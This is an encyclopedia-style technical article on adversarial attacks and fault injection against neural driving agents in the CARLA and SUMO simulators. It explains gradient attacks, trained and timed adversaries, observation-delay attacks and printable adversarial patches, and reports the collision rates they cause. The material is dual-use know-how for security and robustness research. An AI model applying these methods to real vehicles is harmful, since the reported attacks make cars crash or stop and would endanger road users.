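# Adversarial attacks and software faults injected into reinforcement-learning and other trained driving agents

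## How a trained driving agent works and where it can be disturbed

A driving agent is software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. In a trained driving agent, a neural network does most of this conversion, and engineers train the network instead of writing a rule for every situation. The network acts as the agent's policy, the function that gives an action for each observation.

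Researchers deliberately cause faults to see how such an agent behaves when something goes wrong. They alter a camera image, overwrite a number inside the network, delay a command or break the surrounding code, and then count collisions, lane departures and ignored red lights. The practice comes from two fields. Engineers of dependable computers use fault injection, which means introducing defects to see whether a system tolerates them. Adversarial attacks come from machine learning, where researchers found that a small, carefully computed change to an input can make a network's output badly wrong.

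Most of this work uses CARLA, an open-source city-driving simulator built on the Unreal Engine 4 game engine, with towns, traffic, pedestrians and adjustable weather. CARLA gives an agent simulated camera images and other readings, applies the commands the agent returns, and logs the vehicle's position, speed, collisions and traffic violations. Its public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard, has collected driving agents since 2019, many with open code and weights.

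Results from a simulator do not automatically carry over to real roads. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) attributes the shortage of real-world deployments to the fact that policies trained in simulators often need inputs that no real vehicle has, such as exact overhead maps, and that their commands are suited to the simulator's vehicle dynamics.

### One time step

One example of a trained driving agent is the one in *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), which was trained by imitation. At each step it receives an observation, which consists of one colour image of 384 × 160 pixels from a forward camera and the vehicle's current speed. It also receives one of four commands from a simple navigation system (follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight).

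A convolutional network, a stack of layers that pass small filters across the image, converts these inputs into one heatmap for each waypoint, a predicted future position of the vehicle. Each heatmap is a grid of 96 × 40 cells laid over the image, and the waypoint is the average of the cell positions, weighted by heat. The navigation command selects one of four sets of waypoints, and a fixed geometric formula converts the chosen set from the camera's view to the vehicle's coordinates.

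Two PID controllers (proportional–integral–derivative, a standard feedback rule that shrinks the gap between a target value and a measured one) then turn the network's waypoints into driving commands. The target speed is the average distance between neighbouring waypoints divided by the time between them, and the agent brakes only when this target falls below 2 km/h. For steering, the controller fits a circular arc to all the waypoints and aims at a point on the arc. The simulator then applies the three commands, moves the world forward and produces the next image.

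The arc reduces the effect of an error in a single waypoint, but not of an error that shifts all the waypoints to the same side. An error that moves the waypoints closer together slows the car down.

In code, the cycle is a loop of three calls that fetch the observation, compute the control and apply it. In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) used this loop to structure the best-known campaign that combines attacks and faults, which targeted Chen and colleagues' agent.

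Other agents differ in what comes after the network. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines nine open-source agents from the Leaderboard. All nine take camera images; six predict waypoints and four predict steering, throttle and brake directly (one does both). Some also use hand-written rules. In NEAT and TCP, two agents trained by imitation, a rule compares the predicted waypoints with the next GPS target on the route. If the waypoints point too far away from the target, the agent steers by the target instead, so the car may stay on course even when the network is misled.

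### Learning from reward and learning from examples

In reinforcement learning (RL) the engineers supply no correct answers, only a score. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ so as to maximise the expected discounted reward:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive time steps, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the drives that the policy produces.

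In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent entirely by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is the percentage of the route completed in that step, multiplied by penalty factors between 0 and 1 for lesser offences such as speeding. Colliding or running a red light ends the episode and subtracts one further point. Training took 300 million simulator samples. The agent works from an exact overhead map from the simulator, so an attack on camera pixels would not affect it, although a tester could still corrupt the map.

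Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe a current agent, built at Qualcomm, that drives from camera images. They judged that RL from scratch would take too much computation for a network of this size, so they trained it first by imitation on about 3.1 million samples and then by RL on 100 million samples from 64 copies of CARLA running in parallel. During RL they froze the layers that process the image and trained only an added part that makes limited corrections to the waypoints and the target speed. On a benchmark of 36 long routes, the RL stage raised the driving score (route completion, reduced for every infraction) from 18.4 to 39.9 and the success rate from zero to 25 per cent. CaRL, with its exact map, had reached a driving score of 64 on the same benchmark.

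Imitation learning replaces the score with an expert's answers. The agent of Chen and colleagues minimises

L(θ) = E[‖w − ŵ‖₁]

where w stands for the teacher's waypoints, ŵ for the network's, and the bars for the sum of the absolute differences between them. The teaching went in two stages. A first network, with access to an exact map, copied about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot; the camera-based network then copied the first one.

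Imitation learning is often criticized because its training data contain only the situations the expert encountered. One small mistake takes the car somewhere the expert never was, where another mistake is more likely, so the errors compound. Jaeger and colleagues argue that RL avoids this problem because the policy trains on the results of its own actions. But Chen and colleagues' agent, though trained by imitation, also learned partly from its own driving. In the last phase of training, its camera-based network drove while its teacher supplied the right waypoints for wherever the car ended up, a procedure known as DAgger.

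Whether a finding about an imitation-trained agent holds for an RL-trained one depends on what the tester disturbed. An altered pixel or a corrupted neuron affects the same kind of arithmetic in both, and CLEAR's image-processing layers were trained by imitation anyway. Recovery after the disturbance may differ, because RL training includes drives in which the policy had already made a mistake and had to continue. Experiments are needed to show whether that practice helps against a perturbation computed to defeat the policy. Collision rates measured for one kind of agent should not be applied to the other without a new test.

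### Faults, errors and failures in a system without a specification

A tester of ordinary software compares the output for a given input with a written specification. A colour camera image of 384 × 160 pixels holds 184,320 numbers, so there are too many possible images for anyone to write down the correct waypoints for each. The tester of a driving agent therefore has to judge its driving by what happens on the road.

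There is also no line of code to inspect for a behavior such as stopping at a red light. CLEAR's network joins an image encoder of roughly 300 million parameters to a language model of about half a billion, and nobody can identify which parameters make the car stop.

A driving agent's decisions also affect what it observes next, which makes the effect of a disturbance harder to assess. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a policy that acts 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour. After one wrong steering command, the next image shows a slightly different view, and within seconds the disturbed and undisturbed drives may have no images in common. Comparing them frame by frame then means little. The error may grow, or the next observation may allow the policy to correct it, and only a closed-loop test, in which actions change later observations, can show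 which happens.

Specialists in fault-tolerant computing began work on a common vocabulary for faults and failures in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) refined and expanded it. The paper defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the established or presumed cause of an error.

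Suppose a bug in a graphics library writes 900 where a neuron should hold 0.9. The bug is the fault and the 900 is the error. If the error shifts the waypoints and the car runs off the road, that is the failure. The terms apply at each level of the system, so wrong waypoints are a failure of the network but only an internal error of the whole agent as long as the car drives properly.

Many errors never affect how the car drives. Testers call this masking, and Avizienis and colleagues give two reasons for it. The system may contain redundancy, planned or accidental, or the wrong value may go unused or be overwritten. A driving agent has many opportunities for both. A later layer may suppress the 900, the steering arc may average out a stray waypoint, and the network recomputes its neurons for the next image. A corrupted weight, however, stays wrong until someone reloads it.

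A fault model is a description of what the tester corrupts, by how much, when and for how long. Piazzesi and colleagues counted anything that changes neurons or weights in the network's convolutions while it runs as a software fault. Strictly speaking, this method injects errors, because it inserts the wrong values a bug might produce instead of the bug itself. This is much quicker than finding realistic bugs, but it does not show how often a real bug would produce such values.

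A campaign is a planned set of drives over chosen scenarios, some with injections and some without. The drives without injections are called golden runs, and they are the baseline for the rest. Trained agents need this baseline because they can fail or behave oddly on their own. The imitation-only version of the network in CLEAR failed all 36 benchmark routes with no injection, so a failed route would not be evidence that an injection had an effect. A policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained with an older, more elaborate reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because it earned reward for every step it stood at a red light and the light would soon turn red again. Without a golden run, a tester could easily have blamed this on an injected fault.

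### Kinds of attack

Avizienis and colleagues class a deliberate attack as a fault as well, a malicious one, and observe that a fault from outside usually needs a weakness already present in the system. In machine learning the types of attack have names of their own. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set them out for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

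- An evasion attack changes the input of a model already in use, so that the output changes while the input stays close to the original.
- A poisoning attack happens during training: the attacker inserts or modifies training data, or tampers with the model's parameters.
- Model extraction obtains information about the model itself, in the extreme case enough to build a working copy.

An attack may be white-box, where the attacker knows the full system, including the network's weights, or black-box, where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two.

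Evasion is the main concern once an agent has finished training and is driving a car, which is why Piazzesi and colleagues used only evasion attacks. Extraction does not itself cause a crash, but it can help an attacker prepare an evasion attack. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe how attackers without access to the weights compute a perturbation on a substitute model and then use it on the real one, expecting the two to react alike. They found only one extraction attack on an RL policy, in which the attacker identified the family of training algorithm the owner had used and then used imitation learning to clone the policy from its observed actions.

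The definition of evasion was developed for classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it causes a wrong label. A policy that outputs waypoints or a steering angle doesn't output a label, so the attacker needs a different goal. For RL agents, Demontis and colleagues distinguish attacks that minimise the total reward from attacks that bring the vehicle into a state the attacker chooses. Where there is no reward, the attacker can target the output directly. For instance, Wong and colleagues computed patterns that pull the waypoints in towards the car to stop it, or bend them towards a chosen steering angle.

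### Six places to interfere

The survey by Demontis and colleagues lists what an attacker can change around an RL policy: the environment, its state, the observation, the action, the reward and the training code. Most of these also apply to an imitation-trained policy, with expert demonstrations in place of the reward. The injection points below include these targets and the places where accidental faults occur.

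| Injection point | What changes | Access required | Malicious or accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Road markings, signs, printed patches, behaviour of other road users | A place along the route; no contact with the vehicle | Mostly malicious; worn markings and odd objects occur by accident |
| Sensor data | Pixels, measured speed or position, after the sensor and before the network | The camera's connection, or the software that carries its images | Both: computed perturbations, or noise and broken sensors |
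| Network values | Neuron outputs and weights | Write access to the memory of the running network; a hardware or software fault needs no attacker | Mostly accidental |
| Surrounding code | Image preparation, controllers, rules, timing | Permission to change or install software on the vehicle | Both: bugs, or an intrusion |
| Control signal | Steering, throttle and brake after the agent has computed them | The link between computer and actuators | Both: a faulty link or actuator, or a manipulated message |
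| Learning process | Training data, demonstrations, rewards, training code | The developer's data or source code, before the vehicle is in use | Both: poisoning, or mistakes in data and code |

In a simulator, the tester already has all of this access. Piazzesi and colleagues replaced each camera image with an altered one by adding two instructions to the agent's code, though they also had to make some repairs to get the attack library to run. They acknowledge that in a real car, cables usually connect the sensors to the computer, so the same attack would require serious physical tampering, but they add that people have hacked vehicles remotely before.

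An attacker needs far less to use a printed patch, which can go on a wall or a stretch of road. But in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, the attacker still had to know the network's weights and could not adjust the patch once it was up. An attacker might know the weights if the car used a model that anyone can download.

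## Altering the image or measurements the agent receives

An attacker who can change the observation after it leaves the sensor can compute a new perturbation at every time step, whereas a printed patch has one fixed pattern. The attacker looks for a perturbation within the limit ε that moves the policy's output in a harmful direction.

### The fast gradient method and its iterated form

Most methods start from a loss L(x, y), which measures how far the network's output for the input x is from the right answer y. Training changes the network's weights to reduce this loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓL(x, y). Each component gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as the input value xᵢ increases.

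For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If no δᵢ may be larger than ε in either direction, each term can add at most ε|gᵢ|. It adds that much when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every input value gives the fast gradient method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The attacker needs the network's weights, one forward pass and one backward pass. To pull the output towards a chosen answer instead, the attacker replaces y with that answer and subtracts the second term.

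In a linear model, tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a steering output is a weighted sum of the 184,320 values in a 384 × 160 colour image, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a mean absolute weight of 0.0001. Changing each value by up to ε = 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels, can shift the output by up to 0.01 × 184,320 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.18. CARLA's steering command runs from −1 to 1, so this is nearly a fifth of the way from straight ahead to full lock. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically shifting the output by about 0.0004 if all the weights are equally large. An agent that tolerates noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

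A real network is not linear, and the gradient changes as the input moves. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵏ⁺¹ = clip(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y))), starting from x⁰ = x

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any value outside the range from x − ε to x + ε to the nearest edge. For images, it also keeps every pixel between black and full brightness. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses nearly the same loop but usually starts from a random point within ε of x.

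The step size α affects the strength of the attack. If α equals the perturbation limit ε divided by the number of steps, the change to an input value reaches the limit only when the gradient for that value keeps the same sign at every step. With a larger α, the change can still reach the limit even if the sign flips along the way.

### Three attacks built for classifiers

NewtonFool also needs the network's gradients, but it works on p(x), the probability that a classifier gives to its current class. To a first approximation, the shortest change that lowers this probability by an amount d is

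δ = −d · ∇p / ‖∇p‖²

The attacker repeats this step, limiting its length each time and not trying to push p below the level of a random guess. NewtonFool has no fixed ε, so a tester has to measure afterwards how much the image changed.

HopSkipJump needs only the classifier's final decision, which makes it a black-box attack. It starts from an image that the classifier already puts in a different class, such as random noise, and proceeds in a loop:

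1. Move along the straight line towards the original image, halving the interval each time, until the decision is about to flip.
2. Submit many slightly different copies of this borderline image and record which ones fall on the wrong side.
3. Average the directions that led to each side, which gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from the correct class.
4. Take a step that way, and return to the first step.

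The altered image gets closer to the original with each round while the decision stays wrong. This often takes thousands of queries for one image. A policy that acts 20 times a second would need 50 seconds to answer 1,000 queries, and by then the car would have moved. In a simulator, the tester can pause the simulation between steps.

A spatial transformation attack tries a grid of small rotations and shifts of the image and keeps the combination that gives the worst result. It too needs only the model's outputs. The tester limits the angle and distance instead of using ε, which has no meaning here because a shift of a few pixels can turn a dark pixel into a bright one. For a driving agent, the attack simulates a camera that has slipped in its mount. In Chen and colleagues' agent, each cell of the waypoint heatmap covers 4 × 4 pixels of the image, so an 8-pixel shift would tend to move the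 waypoints by two cells.

Piazzesi and colleagues ran BIM and these three attacks against that agent, with results that come later, in the account of their campaign.

### Losses for continuous actions

A tester can adapt a classifier attack to a steering command by keeping the gradient methods and replacing the loss. This makes more sense than dividing the steering range into bands and treating each band as a class, because with bands an attack would count as a success even if it moved the command only slightly, across the boundary between two bands.

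One possibility is to make the action as different as possible from the one the policy would have chosen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this the maximal action difference attack. For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean π(s) and covariance Σ, the attacker looks for the altered observation ŝ that maximises

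(π(s) − π(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s) − π(ŝ))

The fast gradient method fails on this loss because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered observation, so the attacker has no initial direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding random noise to the gradient steps.

Alternatively, the attacker can choose a target action a′, such as full acceleration, and minimise ‖π(ŝ) − a′‖². The gradient is then usually nonzero from the start, and the error goes in the direction the attacker picked. But someone has to decide which action would be harmful at that moment.

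The agent's own estimate of value can supply that decision. Many RL algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. One kind of critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The attacker starts from the true state s⁰ and moves the observation step by step down the gradient of

Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ))

so that the policy picks the action with the lowest value. The true state has to stay in the first place, because the car is still where it was, whatever its sensors report. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of this attack, by Pattanaik and colleagues, used the altered state there and worked less well.

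Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm, doesn't learn a Q function. Its critic estimates only V(s), the value of being in a state. Minimising V(ŝ) produces an observation that looks like a bad situation, but it may not make the agent act badly. For example, an image that looks like an imminent collision has a low value, but a good policy would respond to it by braking. Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa attack instead learns a Q function from the finished policy's behaviour, with a penalty that keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly.

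The attacks were compared on simulated walking robots controlled by a PPO policy. Each scaled measurement could be changed by up to 0.05 for a two-legged walker and 0.075 for a humanoid. The walker earned an average reward of 4,620 undisturbed, 4,480 under random noise, 4,589 under the attack through PPO's own critic, and 4,469 under the maximal action difference attack. Robust Sarsa reduced it to 914. On the humanoid, the maximal action difference attack reduced the reward from 5,271 to 1,140, and Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,036.

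The losses based on action difference and on a target action need no reward, so they work just as well on an agent trained by imitation, with waypoints in place of the action if necessary. To use the value-based loss on such an agent, the tester would first have to define a reward and train a critic for the agent's policy.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

In RL theory, the agent's task is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended this to a policy whose observations an adversary falsifies. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process consists of the states S, the actions A, the reward R, the transition probabilities p, the discount factor γ, and B(s), the set of false observations that the adversary may present in state s. In their experiments, B(s) contained every observation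 within ε of the true measurements.

The adversary replaces s with some ŝ from B(s). The policy acts on ŝ, but the world moves on from s. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the strongest possible adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side again and again, from any starting guess, converges to the correct Ṽ.

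The largest error in one step does not always do the most harm, because the term γṼ(s′) makes the adversary minimise the reward of the whole remaining drive. The equation does not include the size of the error. Suppose a policy is about to give way at a junction with an acceleration command of −0.3, and the attacker can change it to either −1 or +0.2. The maximal action difference attack picks −1, because this changes the command by 0.7 rather than 0.5, but the car then brakes harder and stays safe. Changing the command to +0.2 would send the car into the junction.

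Under the same formulation, a robust policy may need to act at random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that does not. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the adversary swaps the observations and the normally optimal policy earns nothing, while one that acts at random still earns something. In some cases no policy is best in every state, so a designer has to trade performance in one situation for performance in another.

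They also bound the damage. The loss of value is at most α times the largest difference, in total variation distance, between the policy's action probabilities for true and for altered observations, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

This guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the values of any two policies differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if an attack changes the action probabilities by less than about 1 per cent.

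Attacking a fixed policy can be framed as a Markov decision process in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so an attacker can solve it with RL. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a network in this way to perturb the agent's observations at each step. The method needs no gradients from the policy because it treats the policy as part of the environment.

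A simulated four-legged robot that normally earned a reward of 5,687 earned 1,759 under the maximal action difference attack, 268 under Robust Sarsa and −872 under the trained adversary. The older attacks made the robot stop, while the trained adversary made it walk backwards. The trained adversary had a smaller advantage on a one-legged robot, which earned 636 under it and 794 under Robust Sarsa. For both of these attacks, the paper reports the best result over several settings, which somewhat favors the attackers.

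In the same paper, an agent crosses a grid using exact tables instead of a neural network. An adversary can repeatedly lead it into traps by shifting its observed position by one cell. A better network would not remove this weakness, because it comes from choosing actions as if the observations were correct.

### Choosing the moment

An adversary that interferes at every step is easier to detect, and much of its interference comes at moments when it can do no harm. In 2017 Lin and colleagues proposed the strategically timed attack, which interferes only when the policy strongly prefers one action over another. The attack starts when the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions exceeds a preset threshold. They reasoned that a policy with no clear preference has little to lose from a wrong choice.

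The rule fits games with a short list of possible moves. A policy that outputs a continuous acceleration has no least preferred action in that sense, and a strong preference for one action doesn't necessarily mean the situation is dangerous. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) also object that someone has to design and tune such thresholds by hand for each task. They instead used RL to train an adversary to choose when to attack.

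Their adversary receives the agent's observation, the action the agent is about to take and the number of attacks left. It outputs two numbers. One triggers an attack when it is positive, and the other is a "lure" action that the fast gradient method or PGD then tries to induce in the agent. The state-adversarial formulation assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state, so when attacks are limited, the state must include the number left.

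The adversary earns a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues decided against using the negative of the agent's reward because the agent earns reward for speed, so the adversary might have learned just to slow the car down.

They tested it in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that doesn't produce camera images, on a left turn across traffic at a junction without signals. The RL-trained agent controls only acceleration. It observes 26 numbers: its own speed and heading, and the distance, direction, speed and heading of each of the six nearest vehicles. A drive lasts at most 30 steps.

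The PPO agent crashed in 10 of 100 test drives without an attack. Attacks that used the fast gradient method to push it towards random actions raised this to 46, with about 26 attacks per drive. A trained adversary that attacked at every step caused 98 crashes with 17 attacks per drive, and the timed adversary caused 96 with 2.5 attacks per drive. When Fan and colleagues let the adversary overwrite the acceleration directly, every drive ended in a crash, so perturbing the measurements was almost as effective as controlling the acceleration.

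The timed attack caused more crashes in denser traffic because there were more cars to hit. When vehicles appeared with a probability of 0.3 per second, it caused crashes in 64 to 84 per cent of drives, depending on the agent and the gradient method. At a probability of 0.7, the range was 88 to 98 per cent.

Two claims in the paper need qualification. Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box, but only the timing part is. The fast gradient method and PGD need gradients, from the agent's network or from a substitute for it. They also report an improvement of at least 130 per cent in "attack efficiency", which they define as

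collision rate × e^(−0.05 × number of attacks)

The constant 0.05 is their choice, and the size of the improvement depends on it.

### The expert-guided attack of 2025

A tight attack budget makes the adversary hard to train because most of its early attempts cause no collision, so it rarely gets a reward. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) address this by having the adversary start by imitating an expert.

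They collected drives in which adversaries trained with the 2024 method had succeeded, and removed some of the steps without an attack, which would otherwise have far outnumbered the rest. This left 250,000 samples, on which they trained the expert by imitation. The expert is an average of five networks, each a "mixture of experts" with three sub-networks and a router that weights their outputs according to the situation.

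The new adversary then trains by PPO, with an added penalty for departing from the expert:

PPO objective − β · D_KL(adversary ‖ expert)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If β were fixed, an imperfect expert would permanently limit the adversary. The method therefore sets β based on the gap between the adversary's recent reward and the best possible reward, so the expert's influence fades as the adversary improves. The adversary earns a reward only when a collision follows one of its attacks.

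The adversary attacked three RL driving policies, one trained with PPO and the others with soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, which both reuse stored experience. Each policy observed the same 26 traffic measurements as before and controlled only acceleration, within ±7.6 m/s² and at speeds up to 15 m/s. The tests, again in SUMO, covered the left turn and a merge from an on-ramp. The adversary could attack in at most 4 of up to 30 time steps, with ε = 0.05, and BIM computed each perturbation in 50 iterations of size ε/50.

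The baselines were three other adversaries, all trained with PPO. The first had no expert, the second was penalized in its reward for its distance from the expert, and the third had to stay within a fixed distance of the expert. The table gives each adversary's collision rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Adversary | PPO, turn | PPO, merge | SAC, turn | SAC, merge | TD3, turn | TD3, merge |
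|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No expert | 54.7 | 82.5 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 39.2 | 65.5 |
| Expert as reward penalty | 53.5 | 76.2 | 78.5 | 68.2 | 79.8 | 59.7 |
| Expert as constraint | 61.5 | 70.3 | 76.8 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 54.2 |
| Expert with fading influence | 63.7 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 56.0 |

The policies almost never crashed on their own. The trained adversaries all made them crash often, in 39 to 83 per cent of drives, after an average of 1.6 to 3.5 attacks.

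The evidence for the new method is weaker than the paper suggests. Its collision rate averages 72 per cent over the six columns, against 64 for the adversary without an expert. But most of that difference comes from the TD3 policy in the left turn, where the results without an expert varied by ±23 points between training runs. Excluding that column, the averages are 71 and 69. In the TD3 merge, the adversary without an expert had a collision rate almost ten points higher.

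The expert alone did poorly in the merge, where it caused collisions in 16 per cent of drives against the PPO policy, compared with 51 per cent in the left turn. A budget of seven attacks raised the rates to 53 per cent in the merge and 67 per cent in the left turn. Doubling ε to 0.1 made the expert more effective in the left turn and slightly less effective in the merge.

The paper's conclusion states that ablation studies, which remove one component at a time, show a clear benefit from both the fading influence and the mixture of experts, but it gives no figures for these studies. The closest available evidence on fading is the comparison with the two baselines that use an expert without the fading schedule. The full method beats the better of these baselines by 0.5 to 6.3 points in five of the table's six columns and trails it by 3.7 points in the sixth. No comparison in the table isolates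 the effect of the mixture of experts.

The victims were also trained for only 14,000 steps each, compared with 512,000 for every adversary. CaRL, the map-based agent of Jaeger and colleagues, was trained on 300 million samples, so it may not fail at the same rate.

With only 26 inputs, the attacker also can't add up many tiny changes. In the linear example, the mean weight would have to be about 0.7 instead of 0.0001 to produce the same shift of 0.18. Attacks on traffic measurements therefore tend to use larger limits, which may correspond to large errors. If an agent divided distances by a sensing range of 200 metres, ε = 0.05 would allow a car to appear 10 metres from its true position.

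Researchers also use trained adversaries of this kind as opponents in adversarial training, a defense covered in a later section. Examples include *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026).

### Attacks on policies that use camera images

All the driving agents discussed so far received short lists of traffic measurements, and the walking robots also observed joint positions and speeds. There is much less evidence on RL-trained policies that drive from images. One project, described on the website of the robotics teaching and research platform Duckietown, altered a PPO agent's images and rewards during training, so it doesn't show how a finished policy reacts.

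Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, attacked trained policies. They trained three RL agents in CARLA that output steering and throttle based on a front camera's colour image, speed and waypoint data. They tested the attacks in dense traffic and clear weather, with up to 50 steps per drive and a limit of 30 attacks.

One of their attacks combines PGD perturbations with a trained adversary that chooses when to apply them. The other, which they devised, replaces either the image or the numerical data with the version from ten steps earlier, without perturbing any pixels. Both parts of the observation are still genuine sensor readings, but they come from different times. An adversary trained by RL chooses when to do this and which part to delay, given the action the policy would otherwise take and the number of attacks left.

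Over 250 drives per agent, the PPO agent crashed in 6.8 per cent of drives without an attack, 16.8 per cent under PGD and 35.6 per cent under the delay attack. The SAC agent crashed in 2.8, 16.8 and 18.2 per cent respectively. The third agent used DARRL, a method designed to resist perturbed observations, though Xiong and Chang trained it on unperturbed ones. It crashed in 2.8 per cent of drives without an attack, 32.2 per cent under PGD and 18.6 per cent under the delay attack. The PGD adversary used about 29 attacks per drive and the delay adversary used 24 to 26.

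Much of the effect comes from timing. When Xiong and Chang delayed a randomly chosen part of the observation at random moments, the PPO agent crashed in 4 per cent of drives. It crashed 10 times, compared with 17 times without an attack, a difference that may well be due to chance.

These collision rates are far below those from SUMO, despite many more attacks per drive, but cameras may not be the reason. The SUMO tests place the car in a left turn or a merge, where one wrong acceleration is enough to cause a crash, whereas during much of a drive through town there is nothing to hit. The tests of the three CARLA agents also don't isolate the effect of altering the image, because the delay adversary could also target the speed and waypoints, and Xiong and Chang expect agents to be more sensitive to changes in these numerical inputs.

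Xiong and Chang attacked a driving policy built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, by delaying only its camera frames. The policy crashed in 62 per cent of drives when the adversary chose when to give it an old image, compared with 2 per cent both without an attack and under projected gradient descent (PGD).

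## Attacks through objects in the scene and through the control signals

An attacker without access to the camera's data can still alter the scene the camera records, usually with a printed patch. The patch's size and angle in the image change as the car approaches, so the same pattern has to mislead the agent from many viewpoints.

### Computing a patch

Wong and colleagues computed and tested their patches entirely in CARLA. They drove the target agent through a chosen location several times and recorded its camera images and the vehicle's state. For each image, they calculated where the patch's corners would lie relative to the camera and drew the patch at the right size and angle. This projection is differentiable, so an optimiser can calculate how changes to the patch's colours affect the network's output.

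The optimiser then looks for the patch p that minimises, over all the recorded images x,

Σₓ α · A(M(x + p)) + β · NPS(p) + γ · TV(p) + η · SAL(p)

M is the agent's network, x + p is the image with the patch drawn in, and α, β, γ and η are weights. The attack loss A is small when the network's output is what the attacker wants. The search uses gradients, like the methods in the previous section, but it has no small limit ε, so the patch may change pixels completely within its own rectangle and nowhere else.

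The other terms keep the patch usable. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the patch contains colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so keeping it low produces smooth areas rather than fine speckle that a camera would blur from a distance. SAL penalises saliency, or how much the patch stands out. The attacker hardly needs this term here, because Wong and colleagues assume that no human is watching the road.

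The attack loss depends on the goal and on what the network outputs. To stop a car whose network outputs a brake command b between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 − b. For a network that outputs waypoints, it is the sum of their squared distances from the car:

A = Σᵢ ‖(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖²

Minimising this pulls the waypoints in towards the car and so slows it down. For a steering attack the loss is

A = w₁(v − v*)² + w₂(s − s*)²

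where v* and s* are the speed and steering angle the attacker wants, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. If the network outputs waypoints, v comes from the length of the predicted path and s from the direction of the waypoints.

Wong and colleagues varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of each patch during optimisation, and blurred it to imitate a distant view. They then loaded the patch into the simulator as a texture and let the unmodified agent drive past it. CARLA's simulated daylight bleached the colours, so they switched off lighting effects on the patch instead of modelling them. A real print would be in sun or shade, so in this respect the simulated attack is easier than the same attack outdoors.

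### Three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

The study tested NEAT, TCP and Rails, which all use camera images but no lidar. NEAT and TCP learned to drive by imitation. Rails comes from *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) by Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl. They used recorded drives to calculate how much reward each possible action would bring, assuming that nothing else on the road would react to the car's actions. They then trained a camera-based network to reproduce these values. This is closer to RL than to imitation, although the network did not learn from its own driving.

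The attacker knew the weights of each network but not the controllers, the rules or the other sensor inputs. The tests used two locations in one CARLA town, a straight road and a right turn, where all three agents normally drive without infractions.

Wong and colleagues tested the stopping attack on the straight road. For TCP, they compared no patch, a patch of random noise, a patch optimised without the corrections for colour and lighting, and a patch optimised with them. Only the last stopped the car, and it did so in all three repetitions. Patches made the same way also stopped NEAT and Rails. In each case the car failed to complete its route.

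The steering attacks on NEAT and TCP failed. The patch was meant to send the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road and to keep it going straight at the turn. On the straight road, TCP's network did produce waypoints that pointed left, but the agent did not send a left-turning command to the vehicle.

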